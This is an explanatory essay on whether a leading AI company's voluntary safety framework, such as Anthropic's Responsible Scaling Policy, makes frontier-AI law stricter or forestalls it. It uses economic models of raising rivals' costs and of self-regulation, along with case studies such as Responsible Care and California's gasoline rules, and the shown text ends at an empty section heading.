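# How a leading firm's stricter safety standard becomes law, and whether this works for frontier AI

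## What it means for a firm's standard to pull the law upward

Companies sometimes hold themselves to a stricter safety rule than the law requires, and lawmakers sometimes later make a similar rule mandatory. In September 2023 Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude AI models, published its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which listed the dangerous abilities it would test its models for and the safeguards each would trigger. No law required such a document. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026), by the research institute GovAI, Anthropic was the first company to publish one, and 11 others have since done the same. In September 2025 California's governor signed SB 53, which requires the largest AI developers to write, publish and comply with such a framework. New York's governor signed a similar law that December, and Illinois's governor did so in July 2026.

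The sequence suggests an upward pull, in which a leading firm's stricter private standard makes the law stricter than it would otherwise have been. When it released the third version of its policy, Anthropic (2026) recalled its hope that such policies would become voluntary industry standards or "go on to inform AI laws". It cited the California and New York laws and the European Union's code of practice for AI developers as examples of governments starting to require frameworks. But a company that acts first and later sees a law it likes has not necessarily caused that law, since legislators may have had other reasons or other models to copy.

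### Private standards and how rules spread

A private standard is a rule that a firm sets for itself, or that a group of firms sets for its members, without being legally required to. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day and the few companies that build them. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a public archive's copy of the statute, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, and requires only developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a framework.

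A safety framework is a company's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and which safeguards each would trigger. It is built from if-then commitments. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023 and later joined Anthropic, gives an example in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). If a model can walk a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, then the developer must make sure that consumers can't easily get that help from it. If the safeguard is not ready, the developer delays the model. The "if" half calls for testing what the model can do, and the "then" half calls for protecting it against misuse and theft. Karnofsky saw this form as politically useful because people who expect the dangerous capability soon and people who doubt it will ever come can accept the same commitment, which for the doubters means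 little more than running the tests. He also presented voluntary commitments as prototypes for regulation.

Whether a private standard makes a good prototype for law depends partly on whether it governs the product sold, as a limit on car exhaust does, or the process of making it. Governments can test an imported car at the border and turn it away, but they cannot tell from a finished AI model whether its developer protected it from theft during training. Safety frameworks cover both product and process. A filter that blocks questions about weapons is part of the product, but much of what SB 53 requires developers to describe is process: how they decide to release a model, secure unreleased models, and manage the risks of using models internally.

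Rules can also spread in two ways. In de facto spread, firms apply one jurisdiction's rule elsewhere although no law there requires it. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine expects this within the United States. Its *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three state laws as a "de facto national compliance standard", because developers will run the same models in those states and in the rest of the country. In de jure spread, other jurisdictions write a similar rule into their own law. Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, credit SB 53 with inspiring the New York and Illinois laws, and the wording of the laws supports this. The statement of legislative intent in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats a sentence of California's, changing only "but" to "and". The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence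 Safety Measures Act* lists the same ten topics for a framework as California's law, in the same order.

Greenleaf notes in *EU AI Act* that people often use "the Brussels effect" loosely for any way that companies or governments abroad come to adopt European Union standards. He counts it as de jure spread when foreign legislatures adopt large parts of the EU's data protection law, and as de facto spread when companies voluntarily use EU rules in their global operations.

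### Four processes that look similar

Anthropic uses the phrase "race to the top" for a situation in which AI companies have reason to strengthen their safeguards rather than weaken them. By its account, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months of the first RSP. If no law had followed, a dozen companies would have had frameworks, but any of them could have withdrawn its own at any time, and the standard would not have pulled the law upward. *Policy Diffusion of Emission Standards* (Saikawa 2013), however, uses the same phrase for the spread of law, in which countries tighten their car-emission rules one after another.

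The California effect and the Brussels effect both start from a law. The political scientist David Vogel uses "California effect" to describe how strict rules in a large, rich market draw other jurisdictions' rules upward through trade. The legal scholar Anu Bradford uses "Brussels effect" to describe how European Union rules become global practice because of the size of the EU market. When a firm's standard pulls the law upward, the firm acts before the legislature does. These processes can happen in sequence, with a firm's standard shaping one jurisdiction's law and the market then spreading that law elsewhere, so evidence that a rule spread widely doesn't show whether it began with a firm or a legislature.

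Regulatory capture is harder to separate from an upward pull because the two can overlap. In capture, a firm or industry shapes the law for its own benefit, but that law can also protect the public better. Saikawa describes carmakers with cleaner technology lobbying governments for emission standards because, without them, competitors could keep selling dirtier cars locally at a lower price. Those firms wanted protection from competition, and the air also got cleaner. Anthropic's support for SB 53 had a commercial side too. When it endorsed the bill, Anthropic (2025) praised "a level playing field where disclosure is mandatory, not optional". Self-interest alone is therefore not enough to identify capture. The test is whether the public ends up with a stricter rule or one that mainly keeps out competitors. SB 53 places its heaviest duties on the largest developers, which counts against the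 suspicion that the leaders wanted a rule only they could afford to follow. Industry influence can also weaken a law. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reported that lobbying by technology companies had weakened SB 53.

Forestalling happens when a voluntary standard reduces the demand for law, so that legislators pass a weaker law or none. At first it can look the same as an upward pull, because in both cases a company publishes a strict policy, others copy it, and officials take an interest. Karnofsky allowed for either outcome. In his post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he recalls hoping that, if political will proved strong, legislators would treat the companies' practices as a "floor" for regulation, and that if it proved weak, those practices "might be the best we could get". A company can forestall law without intending to if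 legislators look at its framework and conclude that the problem is already being handled.

### The argument in six premises

For one firm's rule to become law, and then law in many places, six things have to go right.

1. The leader gains when the rule binds its rivals. A private standard costs a firm money or time that its competitors save. Anthropic warned that without SB 53 AI companies "could face growing incentives to dial back their own safety and disclosure programs". A leader that would rather keep its standard as a selling point has much less reason to want a law.

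2. The leader keeps its standard until the law arrives. The wait can be long. More than two years passed between the first RSP and the day SB 53 took effect, and the framework duty in Illinois begins only in January 2028. Companies revise their policies in the meantime, as Anthropic did with its third version in February 2026.

3. The standard raises the demand for law instead of satisfying it. One way this can happen is by example. As *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) argues, a company that publishes detailed capability thresholds or brings in third-party auditors supplies evidence against the claim that such commitments are impractical or premature. Opponents of a law then lose one of their better arguments.

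4. A regulator can check compliance. Otherwise a careless rival can claim to comply at no cost, and the leader is no better off than before. Illinois will require an annual third-party audit, a check by an outside body. But NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) notes that the auditors will confirm whether companies comply with their own standards. A company with an undemanding framework could pass.

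5. Legislators set the law near the leader's level, and no higher government displaces it with something weaker. On the level, Karnofsky finds that the most promising laws have taken over the duty to have a framework, while none has come close to requiring specific, ambitious safeguards or a pause in development. Displacement from above is preemption. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, described a draft federal bill that would override state AI laws and also let the federal government block the release of unsafe models. Preemption could thus leave developers under a stricter rule or a looser one, depending on what replaces the state laws.

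6. Other jurisdictions follow. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) groups California with the European Union and South Korea as places with new transparency requirements, though the Korean rules it describes concern "high-impact" systems in critical sectors and so resemble California's only loosely. It considers it too early to judge in detail what any of these rules will do to companies' practices or to the risks themselves.

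It is hard for all six premises to hold at once. If each had an 80 percent chance of holding, independently of the others, all six would hold about a quarter of the time. They are not independent, because a leader that gains little from binding its rivals also has less reason to keep its standard through a long wait. Not every result requires every premise, either. A firm may press for a law out of conviction, even at a loss, and once legislators have copied its rule into a statute, the statute stays in force even if the firm abandons the rule. A stricter law in California would also be a real gain even if no other state or country copied it.

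### Would the law have been weaker without the firm?

Even if all six premises hold, the firm might have made no difference, because the law would have come anyway. Testing this means comparing the actual law with the one that would have passed if the firm had never adopted its standard, which nobody can observe. Suppose strictness ran on a scale from 0 to 10, with the leader at 8 and the eventual law at 5. If legislators would have stopped at 2 without the leader's example, the leader pulled the law up by three points, even though the law is still much weaker than the leader's own practice. If they would have gone to 7, the leader forestalled a stricter law, although the text of the statute would be the same in both cases.

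A single score cannot capture how strict a real law is. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), which compares the American state laws, finds that New York's text is nearly identical to California's but that its maximum penalty for repeat violations is three times as high, at $3 million. Strictness also depends on the period considered. If a firm brings a law forward by three years, the law is stricter for those three years, but perhaps not afterwards.

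A firm's apparent influence on the law also depends on whether we imagine the world without that firm or without any company's framework. Karnofsky recounts that in 2023 he worked with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to develop the idea of responsible scaling policies and pitch it to companies, so another developer might have published the first one somewhat later if Anthropic hadn't. If no company had published a framework, legislators would have had no working example to point to. Evidence that frameworks in general shaped a law is therefore weaker evidence that the leader did.

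In California, the best sign of a pull is in the statute's findings. The legislature wrote that major developers had already voluntarily made frameworks "an industry best practice" but that some developers' reporting was inconsistent or insufficient, and it called for mandatory reporting. It based the rule on what companies already did and justified it by the gaps in that practice.

A California State Assembly committee analysis gives a rival account of the law's origin, presenting SB 53 as an attempt to carry out the recommendations of a working group that Governor Gavin Newsom convened after vetoing an earlier bill, SB 1047. The analysis calls SB 53 "much narrower than its predecessor". The frameworks may have supplied the law's content while the veto limited how far it could go. Karnofsky observes that regulation can far more easily require what developers already do. This is compatible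 with a firm's standard pulling the law upward, but if existing practice makes a law at that level easy to pass, it may also make anything stricter look unreasonable.

Similarity between two states' laws doesn't prove that either was pulled upward, since New York's rules came to look more like California's by getting weaker. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the legislature passed its bill in June 2025, and the governor then negotiated amendments that became law in March 2026. Andrews, in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, reported that the agreed text scaled back the legislature's bill after pressure from the technology industry and closely followed parts of California's law. Still, the June bill may not show what law New York would otherwise have had, because the governor could have vetoed it, as Newsom vetoed SB 1047.

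## Why a firm would want its own standard imposed on its rivals

A law that made a leading firm's standard compulsory would spare the firm a cost disadvantage. If competitors found compliance harder than the leader did, the law could even leave the leader richer than if nobody had adopted the standard. Economists call this raising rivals' costs, after Salop and Scheffman's *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983). The older idea of how a firm might harm its competitors was predatory pricing, in which it sells at a loss until they give up. According to Hviid and Olczak's *Raising Rivals' Fixed Costs*, Salop and Scheffman thought raising costs was the more credible strategy because it can be profitable in the short run and works even if the rival stays in business. A competitor with higher costs produces less and charges more, which helps the firm immediately.

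A company rarely wins a law by saying that it would hurt competitors. The economist Bruce Yandle, who had worked at the US Federal Trade Commission, explained how such laws pass anyway in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983). His examples go back to London's thirteenth-century weavers, who secured a clause in Magna Carta regulating all cloth woven in the realm. The title refers to American bans on Sunday alcohol sales. As the Cato Institute's *Revisiting Bootleggers & Baptists* retells it, churchgoers supported the bans on moral grounds, and bootleggers supported them because they shut down legal competitors for a day. Yandle concluded that social regulation lasts when both kinds of group want it. On this view, a leading firm's commercial interest helps a safety law, but the law also needs support from others who want it for the sake of safety.

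### A worked example

Suppose two firms sell the same product at a price of 100 minus the total number of units they sell. Each firm chooses the output that maximizes its profit given the other's output, which economists call Cournot competition. If the leader's unit cost is c₁ and the rival's is c₂, the leader sells (100 − 2c₁ + c₂)/3 units. Its profit per unit equals the same number, so its total profit is that number squared. If both firms have a unit cost of 40, each sells 20 units at a price of 60 and earns a profit of 400.

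A safety standard would add 2 to the leader's cost per unit and 10 to the rival's. If the leader adopts it alone, its profit falls to about 348. If a law binds both firms, the leader earns 484 and the rival 196. The table also shows what happens if the standard adds 10 to each firm's cost per unit.

| | Standard costs leader 2, rival 10: leader's profit / rival's profit | Standard costs each firm 10: leader's profit / rival's profit |
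|---|---|---|
| Neither firm meets the standard | 400 / 400 | 400 / 400 |
| Only the leader meets it | 348 / 427 | 178 / 544 |
| The law binds both | 484 / 196 | 278 / 278 |

Suppose the standard adds a to the leader's unit cost and b to the rival's. Under the law the leader sells (60 − 2a + b)/3 units, and it earns more than 400 only if it sells more than 20. The leader therefore prefers the law to no standard only if b is greater than 2a, that is, if the rival's added cost is more than twice the leader's. The leader's own cost counts double because it reduces the leader's output directly, while the rival's cost helps the leader only through the sales the rival gives up.

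But a leader that has already adopted the standard may be comparing the law with being the only firm to follow it, and then any added cost for the rival makes the law attractive. When the standard costs both firms 10, the leader earns 178 if it follows the standard alone and 278 under the law. It would earn 400 by dropping the standard. A firm without a cost advantage can therefore lobby sincerely for a law and still be tempted to abandon its own commitment before the law takes effect.

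The "more than twice" rule applies only when there are two firms. *The Enemy of My Enemy* (Kennard 2020) uses the same kind of model to explain why some companies support climate regulation, and its appendix extends the model to larger industries. With N firms, the rivals' average added cost must be more than N/(N − 1) times the leader's. For five firms that is 1.25 times, so a modest advantage is enough. The threshold rises if some competitors are abroad and escape the law. If the law binds only the leader and two of its four rivals, those two rivals' average added cost must be at least 2.5 times the leader's.

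If the standard costs a lump sum instead of an amount per unit, both firms still sell 20 units, so the rival earns less but the leader earns no more. The leader gains only if the sum is large enough to drive the rival out. The leader would then earn 900 a year as a monopolist, before paying its own compliance costs. The cost of testing an AI model for dangerous abilities is closer to a lump sum, because it does not grow with each new user.

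### Why comply before the law requires it?

Even a leader with a large cost advantage would earn the most by ignoring the standard until it became law. It would earn 400 before then and 484 afterwards. If the profits in the table are yearly, complying early would cost it 52 a year, and it isn't obvious why it would pay that.

One answer is that early compliance signals to the government what compliance costs. In *A signaling model of environmental overcompliance* (Denicolò 2008), the firms know how much a cleaner technology costs and the government does not. The government wants to require the technology only if it is cheap, and at first it is too doubtful to act. The leader can adopt the technology voluntarily to show that it is cheap.

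In the two-firm example, suppose the standard costs the leader either 2 or 5 a unit, and costs the rival 8 more than the leader in both cases. A law requiring the standard raises the price and reduces output. Buyers and firms together lose 272 a year if the standard is cheap and 412 if it is expensive. A government that values the harm prevented at 300 a year therefore wants the law only if the standard is cheap. Without further information, it would have to be more than 80 percent sure of that before acting.

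The government has no reason to believe a leader that says compliance is cheap, because the leader gains from the law whether compliance is cheap (84 a year) or expensive (41 a year). Early compliance is harder to fake because it costs the leader 52 a year if the standard is cheap and 122 if it is expensive. If a year of early compliance brings a law that lasts two years, a low-cost leader spends 52 to gain 168, while a high-cost leader would spend 122 to gain only 82. Only the low-cost leader has reason to comply early, so the government can infer from early compliance that the standard is cheap to meet.

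Laws often last much longer than two years. Over ten years the high-cost leader would gain 410 for its outlay of 122, so it would profit from bluffing too. Denicolò finds that in this situation even high-cost leaders sometimes comply early, and the government sometimes passes a law that costs society more than it is worth. He also finds a second possible outcome, in which no firm complies early and the government never regulates. A leader has a reason to seek the law only if it gains from it. When two firms compete on quantity, his condition for this is again that the rival's added cost is more than twice the leader's.

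Denicolò's main example is California's cleaner-gasoline rules of the early 1990s. The oil industry's association strongly opposed them, but Arco, the largest firm, supported them. Arco had developed a cleaner gasoline in the 1980s and asked the state to base its standard on that fuel. Denicolò cites evidence that the industry became more concentrated after the rules tightened, which suggests that Arco may have gained at its rivals' expense. The case fits the model, but it does not show that the regulator learned from Arco's early investment rather than from its lobbying. The two are hard to separate because firms can also give regulators information directly. *For Safety or Profit?* (2019) argues that companies obtain stricter standards on their own products by choosing which scientific evidence to give regulators.

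*The strategic use of innovation to influence regulatory standards* (Puller 2006) reaches a similar result without any hidden information. The regulator announces a standard, firms invest in cheaper ways to meet it, and the regulator then revises the standard based on their results. A firm that innovates successfully can expect a tougher rule. A monopolist only loses from this, and in Puller's simulation it does not innovate at all. With two competitors, the tougher rule also burdens the other firm, which gives each of them a reason to innovate. Competition therefore makes it much less harmful for the regulator to be free to change the standard. Without a binding promise, the regulator achieves 83 percent of the possible welfare gain with a monopolist and 99 percent with two competing firms.

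The motive weakens if rivals can copy the leader. In Puller's simulation, neither firm innovates when 80 percent or more of each firm's innovation leaks to the other. A bigger cost gap between the firms does not always help the leader. If the rival's costs are moderately higher, the regulator eases the standard to keep the market competitive. If they are much higher, it sets a strict standard and lets the rival go out of business. If they are higher still, it does not regulate at all, so a leader can be too far ahead for a regulator to impose its standard on everyone. Puller warns that these results depend on the numbers and equations he chose.

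In Lutz, Lyon and Maxwell's *Quality Leadership When Regulatory Standards Are Forthcoming* (2000), the leading firm instead benefits from a weaker standard. In the model, buyers pay more for the better product, and the leader profits from the gap between its quality and its rival's. A strict minimum standard would narrow that gap by forcing the rival to improve. By committing to high quality before the government acts, the leader limits what a strict rule can achieve, so the regulator sets a weaker minimum than it otherwise would have.

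The models' predictions differ mainly because the leader's advantage comes from different sources. Denicolò and Puller assume that buyers do not care which firm is cleaner, so the leader's advantage is that it can comply more cheaply, and only a law can turn that into profit. In Denicolò's model the government can also learn from what firms do, while in Puller's it adjusts the rule to what firms can do. In Lutz, Lyon and Maxwell's model, buyers already pay the leader extra for its quality, and a strict law would reduce that premium. To predict what a particular company will want, it helps to ask whether its customers pay extra for its standard and whether they would still do so if every competitor had to meet it.

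Firms' behaviour alone may not show which model applies. Denicolò reports that Lutz, Lyon and Maxwell studied two American laws, on appliance efficiency in 1987 and air pollution in 1990, and found that firms had done more than the old rules required before the new ones came in. The researchers could not tell whether the firms were trying to influence the new standards or just preparing for them.

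### Which companies supported climate regulation?

Kennard tested the cost argument on the American Clean Energy and Security Act, a bill to cap greenhouse gas emissions and let companies trade permits. The House of Representatives passed it in June 2009, but it stalled in the Senate. Many companies opposed it, but Kennard estimates that at least about a third of the firms that lobbied on the bill supported it.

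The aluminium industry was split over the bill. Alcoa, which had long-term contracts for hydroelectric power to supply nearly 70 percent of its smelting, backed it. Alcoa also belonged to a business group whose draft was the direct model for the House text. Its competitor Noranda, whose only smelter bought electricity from a utility that burned almost nothing but coal, lobbied against the bill and threatened to move to Mexico.

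To see whether this pattern was general, Kennard collected data on 8,216 publicly traded American firms in 276 industries. A firm counted as a supporter if it both disclosed lobbying and publicly backed the bill. Kennard estimated the bill's cost to each firm's competitors in two ways, by the share of them in places that relied heavily on coal for electricity and by the share in places with coal reserves. Kennard then compared firms, holding constant features such as market share and whether a firm was a multinational. Missing data reduced the sample to 531 firms for the electricity measure and about 2,700 for the reserves measure.

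Firms whose competitors faced higher costs were more likely to support the bill. A one-standard-deviation increase in competitors' costs, starting from the average, raised the probability of supportive lobbying by around 70 percent relative to the base rate. Even so, fewer than 1 percent of firms in the sample lobbied in favour.

The firm's own location in a high-cost area made no statistically significant difference. Kennard takes this as a sign that relative costs matter more than absolute ones. This only partly supports the model, though, because the "more than twice" rule depends on a firm's own costs as well as its rival's. Crude measurement might explain the missing effect, since Kennard located firms by their headquarters, and about 15 percent of a random sample of 100 firms produced nothing there. Kennard also calls the estimates "purely correlational". The study covers which firms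 stood to gain from a law, but not whether they had first adopted a strict standard of their own, so it tests the motive for an upward pull more directly than the pull itself.

Other research on climate policy is broadly consistent with the cost argument. *Corporate Environmental Performance and Lobbying* (Delmas, Lim and Nairn-Birch, 2016) proposed that the cleanest and dirtiest firms spend more on climate lobbying than those in between. *Who Governs Climate Change?* found that House support for the same 2009 bill was higher in districts with more clean-technology firms and lower in districts with more carbon-intensive ones.

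A company may also discover only after a law has passed that the law gives it an advantage. Xcel Energy, Colorado's largest electricity provider, opposed a state renewable-energy requirement that voters approved in 2004. It then found that the rule hurt its main competitors, which ran older and less efficient gas plants, far more than it hurt Xcel. By 2007 it was campaigning for a stricter requirement. *How foes become allies* (Vormedal and Meckling, 2023) develops a general theory of how firms move from opposing regulation to supporting it over several rounds of policymaking. Xcel changed its position only after voters had acted, so its support is evidence of a firm raising its rivals' costs, but not of a private standard leading to law.

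The 2009 bill failed despite corporate support. In the appendix's version of the model, companies that favour regulation can tip the decision only once public support has reached a certain level. Kennard links the bill's failure to falling support among Republican voters, which in Yandle's terms means it had plenty of bootleggers but too few Baptists.

### When does a self-interested rule serve the public?

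The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries generally acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. The leader in the worked example fits his description. It gains 84 from the law, while its rival loses 204 and buyers lose 152. It would want the law even if the standard prevented no harm, so its support is no evidence that the law is a good idea.

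The leader's support for the law is no evidence that the law is a bad idea either. Society as a whole loses 272 in profits and benefits to buyers, so the law is worth having if it prevents more than 272 worth of harm. Whether it does depends on the pollution or the accidents, which the leader's calculation leaves out. Even a law that keeps competitors out can pass this test. Denicolò describes a case where a newcomer would enter the market only if it could use the dirty technology, so regulation leaves the existing firm with a monopoly. Buyers pay more, but the public is still better off if the dirty technology does enough damage.

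How legislators write the rule affects how much the public pays for protection. While California was drafting its gasoline rules, another oil company, Unocal, was applying for patents on cleaner fuel. According to Puller, Unocal showed the state's regulator in June 1991 that refiners could cut emissions fairly cheaply, but didn't mention its patent application. That November the regulator adopted standards that overlapped with key parts of the application. Unocal announced in January 1995 that it would collect royalties, and the courts allowed it 5.75 cents a gallon from refiners that infringed the patent. Californians got cleaner gasoline, but the regulator had chosen the standard without knowing that one firm could charge the others for meeting it. A rule that sets a level of safety and lets firms choose how to reach it carries less of this risk, unless the leader has patented every practical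 method.

Even with good drafting, the leader may have the least reason to support the laws that would protect the public most cheaply, because its support depends on how much a law hurts its competitors. Suppose that in the worked example the rival's cost of compliance fell from 10 to 3. The law would then cost society about 130 instead of 272. But the rival's cost would be less than twice the leader's own cost of 2, so the leader would earn about 387 under the law and would prefer no standard at all. Kennard's model has the same feature, and in some cases regulation becomes weaker as compliance gets cheaper for the firm that is behind.

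## When a voluntary standard takes the place of law

A firm may adopt a voluntary standard even when a law would cost it more than it would gain from the law's burden on competitors, because the voluntary standard can make the law less likely. If this is what usually happens, private standards keep the law weaker than it would otherwise be. A technical director of the American home-appliance manufacturers' association said that the only way to avoid government regulation was "to move faster than the government". In 1995 six of Wall Street's biggest securities firms tightened their controls on derivatives trading to try to prevent legal restrictions.

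Both examples appear in Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett's *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (1998), a working paper that became a journal article in 2000. The paper also models how forestalling works. Economists often say that such firms "preempt" regulation, a usage unrelated to the preemption of state laws.

### Doing just enough

In the model, firms first choose how much pollution to cut voluntarily. Citizens see these cuts and decide whether to campaign for a law. If they do, both sides lobby, and the balance of pressure determines how much more pollution the law requires firms to cut. The firms then produce and sell their goods.

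Before citizens can lobby for a law, they have to learn how the pollution affects them, find others who agree and settle on a strategy. Firms organise more easily because there are fewer of them and they already know what regulation would cost them. Citizens will therefore put up with a voluntary standard weaker than the law they could win, as long as the difference matters less to them than the effort and expense of campaigning for the law.

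Suppose that strictness runs from 0 to 10 and that each point is worth 10 to citizens. If the industry does nothing, a campaign would win a law at 6, worth 60. Organising costs 20 and lobbying costs 10, leaving citizens with a net gain of 30. A voluntary standard of 3 is also worth 30, but citizens could keep that benefit and still campaign for more. Say that each voluntary point raises the level a campaign would reach by 0.3 and cuts the citizens' lobbying cost by 1. At a voluntary standard of 5, a campaign would win a law at 7.5, worth 75. After subtracting 5 for lobbying and 20 for organising, citizens would have 50, the same as without a campaign, so the industry can stop at 5 and no law passes.

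The more it costs citizens to organise, the less the industry has to do. If the cost rises from 20 to 35, a voluntary standard of 2.5 is enough to prevent a campaign. At 50, citizens would not campaign even if the industry did nothing, so it does nothing. If organising were free, the industry would have to go above 8 to prevent a campaign, and it might prefer to fight and accept a law at 6. Voluntary standards should therefore appear where the threat of law is credible but not so strong that the industry would rather accept the law.

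In the example, citizens get a weaker rule than the law would have given them but are still better off (50 instead of 30), because nobody paid for a campaign. Maxwell and colleagues prove that citizens in their model are better off whenever firms forestall a law, provided that one side's lobbying doesn't much change how well the other side's works. They conclude that antitrust authorities should let firms coordinate on pollution cuts, since each firm would otherwise prefer to leave the expense to the others. *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, a later model that follows the contest over time, is less favourable, because the possibility of self-regulation causes delays as well as saving administrative costs.

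Two assumptions limit how well the result applies to a leading firm with a published policy. First, all the firms in the model are identical, so none can gain by raising its rivals' costs, and the model leaves out a leader that would want a law. Second, the model treats the voluntary cuts as binding, for example because the firms have built them into their plants. Maxwell and colleagues note that the cuts would otherwise have no strategic effect, since citizens would have no reason to rely on them. A published policy is much easier to change than a factory.

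### Toxic emissions in American states

Maxwell and colleagues tested the model's main prediction, that firms clean up more when the threat of regulation is greater, on 17 toxic chemicals whose release the government did not restrict. American manufacturers have had to report such releases to a public register, the Toxic Release Inventory, since 1987. Total releases of the 17 chemicals fell by 40 percent between 1987 and 1992.

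They compared states over those six years to see whether the threat of law explained the pattern. They measured the threat by the number of members per thousand residents in two conservation groups, the Sierra Club and the Natural Resources Defense Council. Members care about pollution and are already organised, so they can campaign more easily. Because pollution might affect membership, the researchers used membership predicted from features such as education and voting instead of the actual figure.

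States with more members had lower emissions per dollar of goods shipped by the main polluting industries. One extra member per thousand residents was associated with emissions about 5 percent below the national average. This difference is modest, equal to roughly half a year of the decline under way in every state. Emission rates also converged across all states except Montana. Maxwell and colleagues suggest that organising there was still too difficult for citizens to pose a threat, and they point to the state's long domination by one copper company.

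These results fit the first half of the argument, that firms respond to the threat of a law. They provide little evidence about the second half, that this response wards off the law, because the study did not measure whether cleaner states went on to pass fewer or weaker rules. The study also could not test what the public register contributed, because no comparable data exist from before 1987.

### Do voluntary programmes reduce the demand for law?

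Malhotra, Monin and Tomz tested the second half directly in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (2018). They ran experiments to measure how three groups that press for environmental rules (voters, activists and government officials) responded when firms set up voluntary environmental programmes. The conservation group Audubon helped them reach the activists. Relatively modest programmes dissuaded all three groups from seeking much tougher government regulation, and the effect was strongest when every company in the industry had joined.

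The results for activists and officials matter most for the theory because voters rarely start a campaign for a law. If a modest programme satisfies the people who would organise a campaign, voters may never hear that a stricter rule was possible. Malhotra wrote for Stanford's business school (Stanford GSB, 2019) that firms are signalling that they are trying to solve the problem themselves and that onerous regulation is unnecessary.

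Corporate action can also have the opposite effect. The two studies in *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* found that when companies announce that they are changing a practice, public support for a law requiring the same change can rise, though the effect depends on people's politics. One explanation is that the announcement shows people that the issue needs a rule. The paper notes that scholars had rarely asked whether private standards change what voters want, and names Malhotra, Monin and Tomz as an exception.

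The two findings are compatible because they concern different laws. Malhotra and colleagues asked about regulation stricter than the voluntary programme, while the other studies asked about laws that would make the companies' own practice compulsory. A company's standard could therefore increase support for a law that matches it and reduce support for a stricter one. If so, the leader's standard would raise the level of the law only if that standard were demanding, and would otherwise hold the law at a modest level.

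### Responsible Care

A voluntary programme that satisfies the public does the most damage if its members don't carry it out. In the worked example, citizens give up a campaign worth 30 in exchange for a standard of 5. If the firms only pretend to meet that standard, the citizens have given up the law and get nothing in return.

The American chemical industry's Responsible Care programme shows how a voluntary standard can take the place of law. A leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, and the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, founded to protect its members from harmful regulation, launched Responsible Care in October 1989 and made it a condition of membership. The programme had more than 100 management practices but no targets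 for results. Its pollution code called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without saying how much, so a company could comply by using less office paper. Each company graded itself once a year. A board member said the approach had no force behind it, and the association had expelled nobody for falling short.

King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the programme changed companies' emissions. Their sample covered 3,606 chemical plants, owned by about 1,500 firms, from 1987 to 1996. About 130 of the firms were members in 1990 and 160 by 1996. Because the members were large companies, they owned about a third of the plants. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its toxicity, then compared each plant's emissions with those expected for a plant of its size and line of business.

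Members polluted more than comparable non-members when the programme began. They were also larger, better known and more concentrated in chemicals, so they had more to lose from the industry's bad reputation. After 1990, members cut their relative emissions more slowly than non-members. This difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms, so it is safer to conclude that membership brought no detectable improvement than that it made companies worse. Toxicity-weighted emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the period, so a member could truthfully advertise large cuts that the programme had not caused.

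Dirtier firms had the most to gain from joining. Outsiders could not easily tell which members had made real changes, so membership helped a dirty company pass for a clean one and did little for companies that were already clean. After an accident, a company could also point to its membership as evidence that it had followed accepted practice and had not been negligent. Joining required little, since nobody checked what members did. Once inside, poor performers had less reason to improve because the pressure on them had eased.

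The evidence has gaps. Members may have reported their emissions more carefully than non-members, which would make them look dirtier by comparison. King and Lenox also measured only toxic releases, and members may have done better on other parts of the codes, such as worker safety. They did not test whether Responsible Care prevented or delayed any law, although Maxwell and colleagues cite a report that Union Carbide used the programme as a reason to refuse stricter environmental practices.

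King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body that inspects American nuclear plants. The institute twice passed its assessments to the government's nuclear regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown. Members therefore knew that a bad report could lead to a shutdown. Responsible Care later moved closer to this model, and has required independent certification of all participants since 2005, according to *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*.

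### What separates the two outcomes

A firm can publish the same standard whether it wants a law or wants to avoid one, but what it asks for afterwards will differ. Arco asked California to base its gasoline rules on the company's own fuel. A City Journal article instead urges AI companies to regulate themselves together, and quotes law professor Aram Gavoor, who says that companies do this partly "to stave off federal or state intervention". Support for a particular bill with penalties is better evidence that a company wants a law than support for regulation in general, which commits it to nothing. But a company may still back a weak bill to avoid a strong one, much as a leader in Lutz, Lyon and Maxwell's model commits early to get a weaker minimum standard.

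Outsiders also need to see which companies comply. Each broken promise then strengthens the case for a binding rule, and legislators can learn from the companies that succeed what the rule should require. Without that visibility, a company can get credit for complying when it hasn't, as with Responsible Care. For the same reason, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, call for disclosures that others can verify. But if citizens can see that a voluntary programme works, they have less reason to campaign for a law, and one may not be needed.

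A voluntary standard can more easily forestall a law when many companies adopt it. When a leader acts alone, its competitors' conduct keeps the problem visible, and only a law can bind them. Officials can more easily believe the problem is being handled when the whole industry signs up, and Malhotra and colleagues found the largest effect in that case. A dozen AI companies now publish safety frameworks, so voluntary standards could realistically forestall legislation on frontier AI. In California, however, the gaps in some companies' reporting were visible enough to become a reason for the law.

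### Do AI companies' commitments reduce support for regulation?

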